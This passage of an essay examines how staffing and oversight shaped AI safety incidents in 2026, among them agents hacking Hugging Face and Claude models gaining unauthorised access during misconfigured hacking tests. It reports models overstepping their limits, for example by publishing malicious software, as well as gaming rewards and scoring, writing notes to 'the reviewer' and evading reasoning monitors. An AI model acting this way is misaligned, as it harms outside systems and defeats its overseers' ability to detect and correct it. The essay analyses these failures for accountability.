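Some agents also objected, recognising that the activity was unauthorised and refusing to take part, but they did not stop the group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main attack quickly joined in.

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety. They worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and took no payment from the company. However, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their review did not cover the company's own investigation or its planned changes. Their findings are therefore good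 evidence of what the agents did, but the public has to rely on OpenAI for most information about what its staff missed in May and June.

OpenAI also described those missed warnings differently in two documents it published on the same day. In the technical report, it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the shorter public account, it wrote "should" instead of "could". OpenAI therefore accepted only in the public account that staff ought to have acted on what they already knew.

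### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

After OpenAI disclosed its agents' involvement, Anthropic checked its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the test computers were connected to the internet.

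Anthropic blamed the open connection on a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that built the tests, and said that neither company knew about it until the review in July. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything either. No specialist had raised an alarm, so no manager had a warning to overrule.

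Anthropic acted quickly once it started looking. It began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July, found worrying examples that day and immediately stopped all its hacking tests. It identified the three incidents the next day. According to his office, US Representative Greg Casar argued in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

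Anthropic's own review also missed a set of tests, which the company found in August while collecting records to show METR, an outside organisation. The tests included a fourth incident, from January, that had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed as different people studied them with different methods. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had repeatedly stated that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that claim in a later assessment, after its researchers had rerun the models from points in the original records, changed the evidence given to them and examined their internal workings. The researchers concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing their task.

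In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers. When the researchers made it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, it acknowledged more risk of real harm but mostly behaved as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

The two explanations require different specialists. Fixing an operational failure takes engineers who can close the connection and check a contractor's work. If a model reasons its way to continuing, alignment researchers are needed too, because the model might do the same elsewhere. If Anthropic had assigned only operations staff to the investigation, it might have closed the connection and stopped there. Who investigates a failure can therefore affect which causes a company finds.

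### Staffing among the causes

Neither company cited a shortage of people in its main public account of these incidents. Anthropic cited the misunderstanding with its partner, the misconfiguration and the lack of real-time monitoring. It later added that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence. OpenAI cited weaknesses in how staff passed on warnings, flaws in its training, and safeguards it used for customers but not in these tests. It estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

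Understaffing could still have caused some of these failures, but outsiders cannot tell without figures on workload. A busy engineer is more likely to leave a connection unchecked or decide that an alert can wait. Companies may also prefer to blame a configuration, which they can fix and announce, rather than a staffing decision made by their executives.

But hiring more people to read the records would not have been enough. The agents in the Hugging Face incident sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, or roughly one every six seconds. Anthropic's widened search covered about 481 million records. An automated scan reduced these to 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. One person working 1,700 hours a year would have needed about 90 years to read those 9.2 million records at one minute each.

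Safety staff will always be few compared with the activity they oversee, so they depend on automated monitors, which can also fail. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. A specialist who knows about this kind of failure might design a monitor that gives more weight to the model's actions.

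Test designers may deserve more attention than they usually get. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent) in the hacking test it used, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm that every task has a solution, because agents facing an impossible one often look for a way around it. A test designer who removed the impossible tasks beforehand might have prevented more trouble than another person watching for alerts.

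### A warning that stopped a training run

Sometimes the people who notice a problem do get it corrected. In February 2026, Anthropic undid three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing signs that the model was learning to cheat. It had begun writing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that didn't mention one, and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a version from before these habits appeared, changed the training tasks and resumed training.

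The company did not identify who noticed the notes or who decided to go back. The decision may have been relatively easy, because the evidence was visible in the model's writing and going back meant losing three days. The Challenger engineers had weaker evidence and were asking to delay a national event. Specialists may prevail more often when they can show a manager the problem and fixing it causes little delay.

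A later experiment supports the decision. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks it had found to reward cheating or be vulnerable to it. In simulations, this model attacked outside systems, interfered with its own scoring and tried to evade monitoring. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much. This is good evidence that removing such tasks makes models safer, but only indirect evidence about staffing, because the experiment varied the training tasks and not the people who checked them.

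### Which failures become public

The February decision became public only because Anthropic described it in August while explaining a later failure. People outside the company might never have heard of it without that failure. Managers have little reason to announce that they nearly trained a model to cheat, and reporters seldom hear about quietly postponed releases.

This makes specialists look more powerless than they are. Suppose they object to 20 releases, and managers heed them 15 times and overrule them 5 times. Three of the five releases made over their objections fail publicly, and the company mentions one of the 15 objections it heeded. Outsiders will know of only these four cases, and may conclude that managers overrule specialists 75 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 25 per cent. They will also miss the two releases that went well despite the warning, and so overestimate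 how often specialists are right.

Disclosure can also depend on luck. Hugging Face detected and announced the attack. OpenAI then discovered its own role, and OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. If Hugging Face had not noticed the attack, Anthropic might not have found its incidents until much later.

Regular reporting reveals other kinds of failure. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to stop models helping with biological weapons had not run on contractor chats for eleven months. The Next Web covered the lapse in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

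Outside reviewers can check such reports only if the company gives them enough access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, was based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review's publication but removed nothing. By contrast, the six METR employees given employee-level access in October may publish assessments of incidents and safety practices without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR also wants independent investigators to assess whether a developer's planned remedies would address the root causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

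These cases cannot show whether a company with few safety specialists has more failures than one with many, because a company that barely looks for failures will have few to report.

### The four questions, case by case

| Case | Who was there? | What did they notice? | Who decided? | What followed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger, 1986 | Engineers and managers, but no safety representative | Cold might stop the seals from working | Thiokol's managers reversed the advice; senior NASA officials approved the launch without knowing of the objections | The shuttle broke apart and seven people died |
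| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Model designers testing by hand | The model felt slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy | Unnamed people at OpenAI, who relied on users' responses | OpenAI released the update and began withdrawing it three days later |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | An internal team, on-call staff and security responders | Unauthorised messages and internet access, but different people held different parts of the picture | On-call staff let a test continue in June; OpenAI did not name who resumed testing in July | Agents broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own systems |
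| Anthropic's hacking tests, 2026 | Anthropic's staff and an outside test builder | Nothing until the review in July | Nobody had a warning to act on before the review; Anthropic then stopped the tests the same day | Models gained unauthorised access to outside systems in four incidents |
| Mythos Preview training, 2026 | Anthropic staff following the training run | The model was learning to cheat | Unnamed people at Anthropic | Anthropic undid three days of training and changed the tasks |
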